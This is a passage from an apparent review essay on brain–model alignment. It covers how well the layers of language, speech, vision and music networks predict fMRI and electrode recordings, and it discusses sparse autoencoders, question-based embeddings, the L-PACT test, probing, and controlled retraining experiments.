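Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the comparison to more language models, three speech networks and recordings from electrodes placed on the brains of nine people. They also tested the rival explanation, prediction, by measuring each layer's surprisal, the error of a readout that guesses the next word. If prediction explained the layer profile, brain scores would rise as surprisal fell, and the correlation would be close to −1. For the fMRI data, the rank correlations across layers were:

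| Model | Brain score and surprisal | Brain score and intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | −0.62 | 0.90 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| OPT, 13 billion | −0.83 | 0.85 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, 410 million | −0.39 | 0.91 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | −0.27 | 0.94 |
| WavLM base-plus (speech) | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| WavLM large (speech) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
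| Whisper large (speech) | −0.98 | 0.97 |

Intrinsic dimension tracks brain scores more consistently than surprisal does, but surprisal does about as well in the two larger OPT models and Whisper. Surprisal falls steadily with depth, so a correlation of −0.83 means that brain scores mostly improve with depth too. In those models, the case for a separate prediction phase therefore depends on a few late layers, where surprisal keeps falling but brain scores get worse.

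Cheng and colleagues then asked whether a high intrinsic dimension is enough to predict brain activity. They gave each word a random vector and transformed the vectors in a way that let them raise the intrinsic dimension. The brain scores of these random features leveled off at a correlation of about 0.04, while the best language-model layers exceeded 0.1 even though their intrinsic dimension was lower. The researchers conclude that a high intrinsic dimension is a symptom of learning rich features of language, some of which happen to predict brain activity.

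Cheng and colleagues also trained WavLM base-plus, the speech network in which intrinsic dimension had failed, to predict fMRI responses directly. Its ninth layer then predicted brain responses better, contained more information about meaning and had a higher intrinsic dimension. This is stronger evidence for the link than correlations across layers, because the researchers changed the brain score themselves. But as they acknowledge, intrinsic dimension measures only how many ways the embeddings vary, not what those ways are.

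### A nearly flat profile

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found that the layers of a multilingual BERT predicted brain activity almost equally well, with no significant difference between most pairs of layers in most brain regions. The average scores followed a shallow curve across layers. The paper calls this curve U-shaped but probably means an upside-down U, since it also says the middle layers performed better. The curve matched neither intrinsic dimension, which peaked at layer 10 of 12, nor surprisal, which dropped most in the last layer.

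This looks like a contradiction of the two-phase account, but the studies differ in almost every choice that could affect a layer profile:

| | Cheng and Antonello | The cross-lingual study |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | OPT and Pythia, which predict the next word | Multilingual BERT, which fills in masked words |
| Listeners | 3, with 20 hours each | 112, with about an hour and a half each |
| Context given to the model | At least 256 tokens | The current sentence, 15 words on average |
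| Unit of brain activity | Single voxels | Averages over 416 regions |
| Text used for intrinsic dimension | 10,000 passages from The Pile | Up to 8,000 tokens per language from the story |

Several of these differences would flatten the profile across layers. If the later layers' main advantage over the early ones is that they combine information from many words, that advantage should be smaller for a single sentence. Averaging over a region can also hide differences between voxels in which layer predicts them best. The cross-lingual scores were very low, with no average above 0.04 for any of the large brain networks, so small differences between layers would be hard to detect.

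The two results are compatible for OPT and Pythia, but conflict if the two-phase account is taken as a general law about language models and brains. The cross-lingual study also tested GPT-2, which predicts the next word as OPT does, and found similarly small differences between its layers. However, it reports intrinsic dimension and surprisal only for the multilingual BERT. Testing OPT on the cross-lingual recordings, with long and short contexts, would show whether the results differ because of the model or the experiment.

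*Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) compared the 10,000 voxels that each layer predicted best and found that their locations were very similar across layers. A middle layer can therefore predict brain activity better than a late one without matching a different part of the brain.

### Splitting an embedding into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can help show which features contribute to a layer's score. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given word. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as places or fear, which the individual numbers in an ordinary embedding rarely do.

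Let **x** be the embedding and **f** the list of features. A common design computes

$$\mathbf f=\max\big(0,\;W_e(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_d)+\mathbf b_e\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_d\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b_d,$$

where training sets the tables of weights *W* and the offsets **b**, and the maximum replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|.$$

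The first term makes the features rebuild the embedding accurately, and the second keeps most of them at zero. Suppose an embedding is (1.4, 1.4) and the autoencoder has features that point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It could use the first two features at a strength of 1.4 each, for a sum of 2.8, or the third alone at a strength of 2. Both rebuild the embedding exactly, but the second term is smaller when the autoencoder uses the single feature.

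Researchers can then predict voxels from the features instead of the embedding. The features contain no information about the text that the embedding lacks, because the autoencoder receives only the embedding. But the maximum makes the features a nonlinear function of the embedding, so a regression on the features could sometimes succeed when a regression on the embedding fails.

### Which kinds of features carry the score

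In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-2 XL, each autoencoder turned 1,600 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. The brain data came from eight people who listened to about six hours of stories, and the analysis covered roughly 5,000 voxels per person in language regions.

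GPT-4 sorted the features into five types: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other. A semantic feature might respond to "terrified of the dark", while a prediction feature tracks how uncertain the model is about the next word. Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. They disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% overall and relabeled 11% of the features it had classified as semantic.

GPT-2 XL predicted the brain best around its middle layers. At layer 24, each set of features gave the following correlations. Squaring them gives a rough idea of how much of the explained variance each set recovers.

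| Features in the regression | Correlation | Share of the variance explained by all features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic only | 0.285 | 88% |
| Random, with the same total variance as the semantic set | 0.213 | 49% |
| Random, with the same number of features | 0.198 | 42% |
| Everything except semantic | 0.189 | 39% |
| Syntactic only | 0.127 | 17% |
| Prediction only | 0.087 | 8% |
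| Lexical only | 0.019 | 0.4% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that semantic features alone recover 94% of the full score, but that figure compares correlations. The random sets recover nearly half the variance, and the features left after removing the semantic ones recover almost as much, so the different types overlap a lot. Semantic features still have a clear advantage, which remains when the researchers treat as mistakes the 11% that the students relabeled (0.274).

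The mix of features changes with depth. Lexical features are most common at the start of GPT-2 XL (55%), semantic features at layer 24 (41%) and prediction features at layer 44 (37%). This pattern matches the two-phase account, though it comes from the features' labels rather than the geometry of the embeddings. The brain scores also rise and fall steeply, from 0.195 at layer 4 to 0.304 at layer 24 and back to 0.198 at layer 44. This suggests that the small differences the cross-lingual study found in GPT-2 may be partly due to that study's recordings and short contexts, or to its use of a smaller version of the model.

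Guo and colleagues also replaced the semantic features with their average values and measured how much worse the regression became. They call the result consistent with a causal role for these features, but it shows what the regression relies on, not what GPT-2 XL uses to write text. The size of the effect is also doubtful, because the reported loss of 0.14 in squared correlation is more than the 0.092 that all the features explain together.

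To see which kinds of meaning predict activity in which parts of the brain, the researchers divided semantic features into five groups, such as emotion and space, and used each group to predict activity in each of five brain regions. Three earlier lines of brain research had suggested ten of the 25 possible pairings of group and region. The paper reports that six of the seven significant pairings were among those ten (*p* = 0.007), although its text lists eight pairings as significant. Because the brain map was mostly known already, the match, if it holds up, is evidence that labels such as "emotion" describe what the model's features respond to.

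### About eighteen features per voxel

A set of 6,700 semantic features can be interpreted only as a category. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) aimed for an explanation of each voxel that was short enough to read. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and brain recordings from eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each in a high-resolution 7-tesla scanner.

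Their main autoencoder was a Matryoshka model, whose roughly 32,000 features form five nested sets. The smallest set alone has to roughly rebuild the embedding, and each larger set corrects errors that remain. Low-numbered features therefore capture general properties, and high-numbered ones capture details.

For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues used the lasso, a regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, to select a few features. They then fitted a ridge regression to these features and the sentence's average surprisal. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted activity about as well as the original embedding did, and better than features from mismatched sentences.

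An earlier analysis of the same recordings had identified voxels that respond to sentences that are hard to process. Surprisal predicted these voxels just as well without the features, so an embedding could predict them well simply because it reflects how unexpected a sentence is. The features clearly improved predictions in voxels that respond more strongly to abstract or to concrete meanings.

Lepori and colleagues labeled the features by hand after reading the passages that activated each one most. Feature 79, which responds to locations and scenes, had a negative weight in the regressions for 156 of the 160 voxels that respond more strongly to abstract meanings. Feature 40, which responds to informal talk about emotions and relationships, had a positive weight in the regressions for 144 of them.

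Feature 44 shows why such labels need care. It responds only to the first token of a sentence, but the researchers averaged each feature over all tokens, so a strength of *a* in a sentence of *N* tokens becomes *a*/*N*. All sentences had the same number of words, but the model splits rare words into several tokens, which lowers the average. The averaged feature therefore indicated rare words, even though the original feature has nothing to do with word choice. Like other simple predictors, it can go unnoticed in a large embedding, yet it was one of the two most widely selected features in the language regions.

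All eight people heard the same 200 sentences, so the consistency across them is weaker evidence than it seems. If scenery happened to correlate with some other property in those sentences, feature 79 could predict activity in every brain because of that property. New sentences would be a better check than more listeners. Lepori and colleagues tested some of the broader results on two other datasets with different sentences or stories. In those datasets too, the features added least to surprisal's predictions in one frontal region and most in the front of the temporal lobe.

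The method also led to a new hypothesis about the brain. Some voxels responded reliably to language but fit neither the difficulty pattern nor the abstract–concrete one. The researchers found a group of 32 that shared ten features, many of them about people, and searched for the same profile in 1,490 other voxels. In five of the eight listeners, 143 of 178 matching voxels (80%) lay in an area of the left temporoparietal junction that other studies link to thinking about other people's minds. The share was 23% for voxels that the features predicted well but with a different profile. The search used no anatomical information, which makes the concentration more convincing.

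The finding most relevant to interpreting the model is that regressions for language regions relied most on the first 128 of the 32,000 features (0.4%), which are the most general. Lepori and colleagues infer that the brain and the model share their most general features, not just assorted details. But the measurements themselves could favor general features. A voxel sums the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it may blur fine distinctions that the neurons make. And a feature that responds to only three sentences out of 200 can do little to improve a prediction, however important it is to the brain. The researchers checked that the more detailed sets contained enough active features, but a larger and more varied set of sentences would test them better.

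### Asking questions instead of reading activations

Someone has to guess what an autoencoder feature means, even when the feature is well labeled. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced QA-Emb, a method in which researchers choose the meanings first. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each ten-word stretch of a story, such as whether it mentions time, and its answers, coded as 1 and 0, form the embedding.

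GPT-4 wrote 674 questions and two smaller models answered them. The answers predicted the brain activity of three people listening to stories with an average correlation of 0.116, which was 5% higher than BERT's and 7% lower than the best LLaMA layer's. The paper reports a 26% gain over Eng1000, an older set of 985 readable features based on which words occur together. However, the averages in a later comparison (0.114 and 0.097) imply a gain of about 18%. In one listener, 29 questions were enough to outperform Eng1000.

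Each question has its own weight in each voxel, so researchers can map it directly. The question about whether a sentence describes a physical setting had high weights in areas known to respond to places. A good brain score is only weak evidence that the answers are right, because errors in single answers partly cancel out. When Benara and colleagues trained a faster model to imitate the answers, it gave a different answer 11.5% of the time, yet the average score fell only from 0.114 to 0.111.

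*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used a much shorter list of such questions, based on theories about what brain areas respond to. According to Nastase's summary in *Open reviews*, 35 questions predicted fMRI activity about as well as the much larger embeddings of a language model.

*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Four language models rate how strongly each of 65 properties applies to a word, on a scale from 0 to 6. The properties, such as color, harm or social interaction, come from earlier neuroscience research. The models also receive the text before the word, so "knife" can get a higher rating for harm in a story about an injury than in one about cooking.

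To check SCRIBE's ratings, Kolling and colleagues had 921 people rate 323 word-property pairs, with the word alone and in sentences meant to weaken or strengthen the association. The average human rating was 2.67 in the weakening sentences, 3.23 without context and 4.23 in the strengthening ones. SCRIBE's averages were lower but in the same order, at 1.58, 2.18 and 3.54. One of SCRIBE's four models had also written the sentences, which may have made the intended shifts easier for SCRIBE to reproduce, so the human ratings are better evidence that the sentences worked.

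In seven people listening to stories, ratings of words in context predicted brain activity better than ratings of the words alone. Both sets of ratings cover the same 65 properties, so the improvement must come from how context changes their values. The brain's responses therefore depend on what a word means in the story, not only on its usual meaning.

SCRIBE did about as well as the 35 questions across the whole brain, but it made a larger unique contribution in the lateral temporal cortex (*p* = 0.039) and the angular gyrus (*p* = 0.023), two regions that other studies link to meaning. This advantage is tentative because, with seven listeners, those *p*-values are consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would double them. SCRIBE's graded scale may also help, since it can distinguish a slight association from a strong one.

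The features in QA-Emb and SCRIBE are a language model's answers to questions about the text, not its activations. On their own, we can therefore use them to learn about the brain, but not about how the model represents anything. The answers to 35 questions can match an embedding's score, but this doesn't show that the embedding contains those answers, just as two audio embeddings can score equally for different reasons.

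They help interpret a model when researchers combine them with its embeddings. Kolling and colleagues began to do this with Llama-2-7b, whose embeddings predicted brain activity better than SCRIBE did. In part of the frontal lobe often linked to grammar, Llama's predictions overlapped more with those of simple syntactic features, such as parts of speech, so some of the model's success there may come from grammar rather than meaning. Adding SCRIBE's 65 ratings to the same regression would show how much of Llama's remaining score they explain, and which voxels depend on something that neither the ratings nor the syntactic features describe.

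## What a prediction score shows about a model

Researchers who check MuLan's embeddings for tempo, key and instruments learn nothing about properties they did not think to check. Denk and colleagues set out to interpret MusicLM's internal representations using brain activity, which nobody needed to label in advance. Brain activity was also an independent reference, because listeners' responses to the recordings do not depend on MuLan and neither network was modeled on the brain. Denk and colleagues call it intriguing that the representations and brain activity correspond at all.

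Researchers can also predict the same brain activity from every part of a model, which lets them compare the parts. Two layers of a network may differ in size and scale, so comparing their activations number by number is meaningless. But researchers can predict the same voxels from each layer and rank the layers by their scores. Cheng and Antonello used such a ranking to help locate where language models shift from describing a text to predicting its next word, without needing to know what each layer contained.

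### The least that a good score proves

Dupré la Tour and colleagues use a good score to draw a conclusion about the voxel. The same score also shows that the network's embedding contains information about something the voxel responds to, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as this kind of "linearly readable information".

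Write *f*(*s*) for the embedding of a clip *s*, and *g*(*s*) for the part of a voxel's response that depends on the clip. A perfect score, after allowing for noise, means that for some weights **b**, and apart from a constant and a scale factor,

$$g(s)\approx \mathbf b\cdot f(s)$$

for all the test clips. The right-hand side is a single number per clip. One voxel therefore tests one direction in MuLan's 128-dimensional space, and even a perfect score leaves the other 127 untested. Many voxels together test more directions, but only as many as their responses differ in.

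The inference also depends on which clips are used. Genre and singing are correlated in the music recordings, so an embedding that encoded only genre could predict a voxel that responds only to voices. The comparison with genre labels rules out genre as the explanation, but not other features that are correlated with what the voxel responds to.

Denk and colleagues combine encoding with decoding because, they acknowledge, encoding alone does not readily reveal what type of information the brain represents. However, *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) cites evidence that researchers cannot always decode from brain activity the model dimensions that help to predict it. For example, if a voxel responds equally to singing and to heavy bass, both dimensions help to predict its activity. But a strong response could come from either one, so nobody can tell from that voxel alone whether the clip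 had singing.

### The same result by different routes

The equation relates the values of *f* and *g*, not the steps that produced them. The clip causes both the embedding and the brain response, but two processes can get the same result from the same input in different ways. For example, one program could sum the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by adding them one at a time, and another could calculate *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both would return 5,050 for *n* = 100, and a regression would predict either program's output perfectly from the other's, but nobody could tell from the outputs which method each program used.

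Telling the programs apart requires looking at intermediate results, such as the partial sums 1, 3, 6 and 10, or changing a step and seeing what happens. Comparisons of layers with brain regions look at intermediate results, but they are still correlations. Höfling and colleagues call for causal tests, and for researchers to commit to which claims a given measure can support. They also warn that larger vision models may predict neural responses better while moving further from the brain's strategy. A rising score from one generation of models to the next would then show only that prediction had improved.

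### Why the score cannot pick out single units

Ridge regression cannot identify which of the 128 numbers in MuLan's embedding are related to activity in the auditory cortex, because rotating the whole embedding leaves every prediction unchanged.

A rotation replaces the table of embeddings *X* with *XA*, where *A* is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that *AA*ᵀ = *A*ᵀ*A* = *I*. All 128 numbers may change, but the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them stay the same. The regression now looks for weights **c** that minimize

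$$\lVert XA\mathbf c-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\mathbf c\rVert^2.$$

Take any weights **b** for the original embedding and set **c** = *A*ᵀ**b**. Then

$$XA\mathbf c=XAA^{\top}\mathbf b=X\mathbf b,\qquad \lVert\mathbf c\rVert^2=\mathbf b^{\top}AA^{\top}\mathbf b=\lVert\mathbf b\rVert^2.$$

Weights **c** on the rotated embedding give the same predictions, error and penalty as weights *A***c** on the original. Each **c** matches exactly one **b** = *A***c**, so the best weights for the rotated embedding are *A*ᵀ times the best original weights. The predictions for new clips are also the same, and cross-validation selects the same α.

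A small case makes this concrete. Suppose a clip has the embedding (2, 1), the first number measures singing, and a voxel responds only to singing. With weights of (1, 0), the predicted response is 2. Now rotate with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the rotation, the embedding is (2, −1) and the weights are (0.6, −0.8), so the prediction is still 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The score is identical, although singing now depends on both numbers in the embedding instead of one.

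This limit matters little for MuLan. Its training loss depends only on dot products between music and text embeddings, which also stay the same when both towers' outputs are rotated together, so the loss gives no individual number its own meaning. The limit matters more for hidden states in networks that process each number separately, for instance by setting negative ones to zero. A single unit in such a network can have a distinct role that a ridge score will not reveal.

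The principal components that Denk and colleagues found in their regression weights are directions that rotate along with the embedding, so each clip and each voxel keeps its position on them. The lasso does depend on the choice of axes, because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which changes with the axes (from 1 to 1.4 in the example). Lepori and colleagues could therefore use the lasso to select individual features, after a sparse autoencoder had supplied useful axes.

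Stretching an embedding, unlike rotating it, can change the score, because the ridge penalty shrinks the contribution of low-variance directions the most. But as *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* points out, embeddings whose variance is spread quite differently can reach similar scores.

### Information that the generator does not use

A regression and a generator can draw on different parts of the same embedding. In MusicLM, the Transformers receive only a rounded version, a 12-token code that holds 120 bits, whereas Denk and colleagues predicted voxel activity from the unrounded numbers. A voxel's score could therefore depend partly on small differences that are lost in rounding. That part of the score would be evidence about MuLan but not about the music that MusicLM produces. Anyone with access to the model could check this by refitting the regressions with rounded embeddings.

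The Transformers might also not use all the information they receive. To find out, researchers have to change the information and check whether the output changes, as Bang, Chung and Kim did when they amplified single layers of a video generator. Several groups have tried interventions on MusicGen, an open text-to-music model from Meta. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (Kanatas, Kong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work. In one study, intervening on a chord's root and third notes made it easier for a linear classifier to classify the chord as major or minor. This suggests that MusicGen encodes whether a chord is major or minor, but not in a form that is easy to decode. An encoding model fitted to the same activations might miss this information for the same reason.

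The brain data could guide an intervention of this kind. The weights for a group of voxels define a direction in MuLan's space. Researchers could move a clip's embedding along that direction, rescale it to length 1, have MusicLM generate music from it, and ask people what had changed. If the new music consistently had more singing, that would show that the direction stands for singing and that MusicLM uses it. Playing the new music to the original listeners in the scanner would test whether the voxels respond as the regression predicts.

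### Low scores and uncertain voxels

A low score has many possible causes besides a lack of information in the embedding. The voxel may be noisy, the property may change too fast for the scanner to capture, or averaging may have removed it, as possibly happened with w2v-BERT-avg.

The loss of tempo in the reconstructions could be due to the beat-estimation software, the scans or MuLan, and researchers could test each separately. Kanatas and colleagues used a published set of beat annotations for GTZAN, which could replace the software's estimates for the original clips. Denk and colleagues suggest predicting tempo directly from the scans, which would bypass MuLan. Researchers could also predict it from MuLan's embeddings without using the scans. If tempo could be predicted accurately from the embeddings but not from the scans, the scans would be the source of the loss.

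How much a high score shows about an embedding also depends on what the voxel responds to. Suppose a voxel responds to both melody and timbre, and its activity is predicted well by 80% of embeddings with melodic information and, because of timbre, by 40% of those without. If an embedding had a 50% chance of containing melodic information before the test, a good score raises that probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the voxel responded to little besides melody, so that only 10% of embeddings without melodic information predicted it well, the same score would raise the probability to 89%.

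For much of the brain, nobody could give such percentages. Raugel and colleagues found that DINOv3, a network that Meta trained on unlabeled images without any text, predicts activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex when people look at photographs. These parts include Brodmann areas 44 and 45, which are best known for their role in language. But the viewers were doing a recognition task throughout, so the activity might reflect memory, attention or silently naming what they saw. All of these depend on the picture, so the prediction score can't show which of them the activity reflects.

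### L-PACT's four gates

Jia turned several of these gaps into a formal test for language models, the Language Predictive, Alignment-pattern, Causal, and Turing-bounded Test, or L-PACT. In Jia's terms, any reproducible statistical association between a model and brain recordings is a correspondence. To count as alignment, it has to pass four gates:

1. **Prediction.** The model's features must predict new brain data better than a simple baseline and better than the best of several severe controls.
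2. **Relations.** The pattern of the model's relations to different recording sites must resemble the pattern of the sites' relations to each other, and resemble it more than the controls' patterns do.
3. **Mechanism stripping.** Removing one kind of information from the features, such as how surprising each word is, must harm predictions of the matching brain signals more than predictions of others.
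4. **Reliability.** The score must reach a set fraction of the agreement between repeated brain measurements.

Each gate counts as 1 if the features pass and 0 if they fail. L-PACT multiplies these four values by two more, one for surviving the severe controls and one for replicating across people and sessions. A single zero makes the product zero, so an excellent score at one gate cannot make up for failure at another.

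Strict controls include random numbers with as many dimensions as the model's features, random numbers that change as smoothly over time as those features do, and the model's own features matched to the wrong times in the recording. If smooth random numbers predict a recording as well as GPT-2's features do, GPT-2's score is not evidence that the brain and the model share information about language.

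Jia applied the test to six language models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters, and to three collections of recordings from 30 people in total. No model passed any gate:

| Test | Comparisons | Positive before controls | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 414 | 35 | 0 |
| Relations | 2,304 | 1,224 | 0 |
| Mechanism stripping | 4,320 | 2,710 | 0 |
| All gates combined | 146 | not applicable | 0 |

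Jia also checked whether the tests could be passed when there was something to find. Simulated data with a planted signal passed all four gates. In the Brain Treebank collection, a session used in place of the model passed the relational test against another session in 744 of 864 comparisons. In another collection, Podcast ECoG, even one person's brain did not pass as a model of another's, so we can learn little about a language model from its failure on those recordings.

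The first row of the table shows that only 35 of the 414 prediction scores, or 8%, were above zero. Jia classifies all 146 combined results as "control-explained", but a control has nothing to explain when the features predict nothing. Other researchers have often obtained positive scores from models of this size, so the analysis may have recovered little of the usual effect. The zero for mechanism stripping is not separate evidence, because Jia accepted a stripping result only if the features had already passed the predictive gate.

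The severe controls also make the test hard to pass. Jia lists eight kinds of control for prediction and compares the model with the best of them. If eight equally good controls had independent random errors, the highest score would typically be 1.4 standard deviations above their average, and a model with a small real advantage would often score below it. Some controls, such as features taken from a different layer of the same model, retain real information about language. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can mask real effects and describes the result as a limit on the evidence, not as a verdict on all language models.

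Finally, none of these results used fMRI recordings. Two collections used electrodes in or on the brain. The third, which supplied 134 of the 146 combined results, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Both methods track activity over milliseconds, and their noise differs from fMRI's. L-PACT's result therefore does not carry over to the music scans, but researchers could apply its gates to them. For example, they could remove from MuLan's embeddings the direction that best separates clips with and without singing. If predictions then got worse mainly in voxels that respond to voices, they would know that the regression had relied on singing there.

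### Probing music generators for music theory

A probe is a small model that predicts a label, such as "minor chord", from a network's activations. Researchers have to choose the labels, and avoiding that choice is the main attraction of predicting brain activity instead. But with a probe, they know exactly what the labels mean.

In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) probed the hidden states of the Transformers that compose the music in MusicGen and Jukebox, an older generator from OpenAI. The brain study of MusicLM left out this kind of activation. They used synthetic clips that varied one property while keeping others fixed or balanced. For chords, they combined 12 root notes, four chord types, three arrangements of the notes and 92 instruments to make 13,248 clips. They ran four seconds of each clip through a generator, averaged the activations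 over time, and trained a small neural network on the averages. For each concept, they report the layer that did best.

As a comparison, they trained probes on MusicGen's audio codec, which compresses the sound before the Transformer receives it, and on standard handcrafted sound features. The scores are accuracies, except for tempo, where they are *R*²:

| Concept | Guessing | Jukebox | MusicGen, small | MusicGen's codec | Handcrafted features |
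|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.729 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| Scales | 0.143 | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.383 | 0.972 |
| Chords | 0.250 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.879 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions | 0.053 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.330 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | 0 | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.677 | 0.833 |

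Probing has shown which musical features can be read from different parts of MusicGen, a level of detail that no brain score has provided. Scales and chord progressions are hard to read from the codec's averaged output but easy to read from the Transformer, so the Transformer makes that information more accessible. Tempo is easy to read almost everywhere in the model. If someone had judged MusicGen only by how well brain scans recover tempo, and the result had been as poor as it was for MusicLM, they might have wrongly concluded that MusicGen lacked tempo information. MuLan could still differ from MusicGen, and the metronome-like clicks used to test tempo are much simpler than songs.

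On clips this simple, though, a high score doesn't show that a model represents more than a description of the sound provides. The handcrafted features average 0.936, between the small MusicGen (0.950) and the large one (0.929). The way the clips were divided into training and test sets may also have raised the scores. If Wei and colleagues split them at random, nearly every test note also occurred in training on other instruments. A probe could then learn which separate pitches count as C without the network representing what they have in common. For tempo, they guarded against this by training on the middle of the range and testing on slower and faster clips.

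The small MusicGen also had a higher average probing score than both larger versions, although MusicGen's developers report that the larger ones produce better music. How easily a probe can detect music theory in a generator is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the generator's music.

Kanatas and colleagues used real music to test every layer of 12 networks, including MusicGen and CLAP, on 15 tasks such as recognizing genre, estimating key and tracking beats. The last layer was on average 6.3 percentage points worse than the best layer for the task in networks that predict the next piece of audio, such as MusicGen, and 3.5 points worse in networks that fill in masked audio, such as w2v-BERT.

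The best layer depended on the task. In the masked networks, key, pitch and chords were easiest to decode about 30% of the way through, genre and mood about halfway, and beats at about 64%. In the next-piece predictors, the best layers for the tonal tasks were closer to the deepest layers. A layer's rank by brain score should therefore depend on which musical properties the chosen voxels respond to, and the layer that scores highest across the auditory cortex may still be a poor choice for decoding key.

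CLAP and another contrastive network followed a third pattern. Most properties were easiest to read near the final layers, but tonal ones were easiest to read in earlier layers. MuLan was also trained contrastively, and Denk and colleagues tested only its final output. If MuLan follows the same pattern, their scores are little evidence of how much information about melody and harmony its earlier layers contain.

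Kanatas and colleagues also looked for properties that could identify good layers without labels. Intrinsic dimension, which tracks brain scores across the layers of many language models, had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with performance on the non-tonal tasks but failed to predict performance on the tonal ones. The best predictor for tonal tasks was a measure of whether the activations change in a regular way when the music moves up or down in pitch, with an average correlation of 0.80. The researchers stress that these links are correlational, and that a powerful probe can score well partly because of its own computation.

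### Changing only the training

To isolate the cause of a gap in brain scores, researchers can train copies of a network that differ in a single respect.

Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of DINOv3 on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. They then used each copy to predict brain activity recorded from people looking at ordinary pictures, eight with fMRI and four with MEG. Training improved the scores of all three copies, but the one trained on photographs did best, even in the primary visual cortex. A network can therefore get better at predicting how people's brains respond to pictures of rooms and faces without being trained on any such pictures, presumably because edges and textures occur in most images. The extra gain from photographs must come from what the network learned from that kind of image.

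Training affected the scores more than size did. It raised the average correlation of the largest DINOv3 from 0.03 to 0.09, so the untrained network already had a third of the final correlation. A network with 1.1 billion parameters had an average correlation of 0.107, compared with 0.096 for one with 21 million. Scores in early visual areas rose first, and those in prefrontal areas needed much more training.

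Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, made a similar comparison for language. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. The last three collections contained the same C functions in three forms. If language models predicted brain activity because they learn abstract structure of any kind, high-level code should have helped more than machine code. If they needed to learn from natural language, English should have stood apart. The scores are correlations, averaged over the twelve layers:

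| Recordings | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 (fMRI, reading passages) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 (fMRI, single sentences) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 (fMRI, listening to stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 (electrodes, word by word) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on English scored clearly higher than models trained on code on the first two sets of recordings, but not on the others. The code-trained models scored close to untrained networks, and their scores did not follow the expected order from Python down to machine code. The table also shows that a raw score can be misleading without an untrained network for comparison. On Tuckute2024, a code-trained model scores 0.266, while an untrained network scores 0.274. Even for the English models, most of the score there comes from something other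 than training, such as the network's design and the regression itself.

Parra then tested what English training contributes. Replacing every content word in the training stories with an invented word did not lower the scores on Pereira-243 (0.115, compared with 0.107 for normal stories). Shuffling the words within sentences lowered them by only 0.004, which could be chance. The benefit therefore does not seem to require familiar content words or, by itself, normal word order. Someone who saw only the final scores might well have concluded that the English models understood the sentences.

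In another experiment, Parra copied all twelve layers of an English model into the code models but kept the code models' word embeddings. Three scores stayed near 0.07 and the fourth fell slightly below zero, all short of the English model's 0.114. When Parra copied the English embeddings too, four layers were enough to reach that level. A layer's score thus depends on both the layer and everything that feeds into it, which complicates the ranking of layers. A high score at layer 4 does not mean that layer 4 itself is mainly responsible for it.

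These comparisons are cleaner than those between finished models, but they have limits. Parra's models made 6.8 passes through the Python files, many of which were duplicates, and only about a third of a pass through the assembly code. Every English model beat every untrained one on the first two sets of recordings, but with only three untrained networks, the advantage of English training over no training was not significant after correction. Raugel and colleagues tested only one family of networks and say it is still unknown what the shared representations contain.

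The MusicLM study has no comparable control in its main results, not even an untrained copy of MuLan. Retraining MuLan would require Google's data, but researchers could train small versions of an open network such as CLAP on the same recordings, some with descriptions of instruments and tempo and others with descriptions of mood and setting. If the versions trained on mood and setting predicted activity in the auditory cortex better, the text would be the likely reason, because the versions would otherwise be the same.
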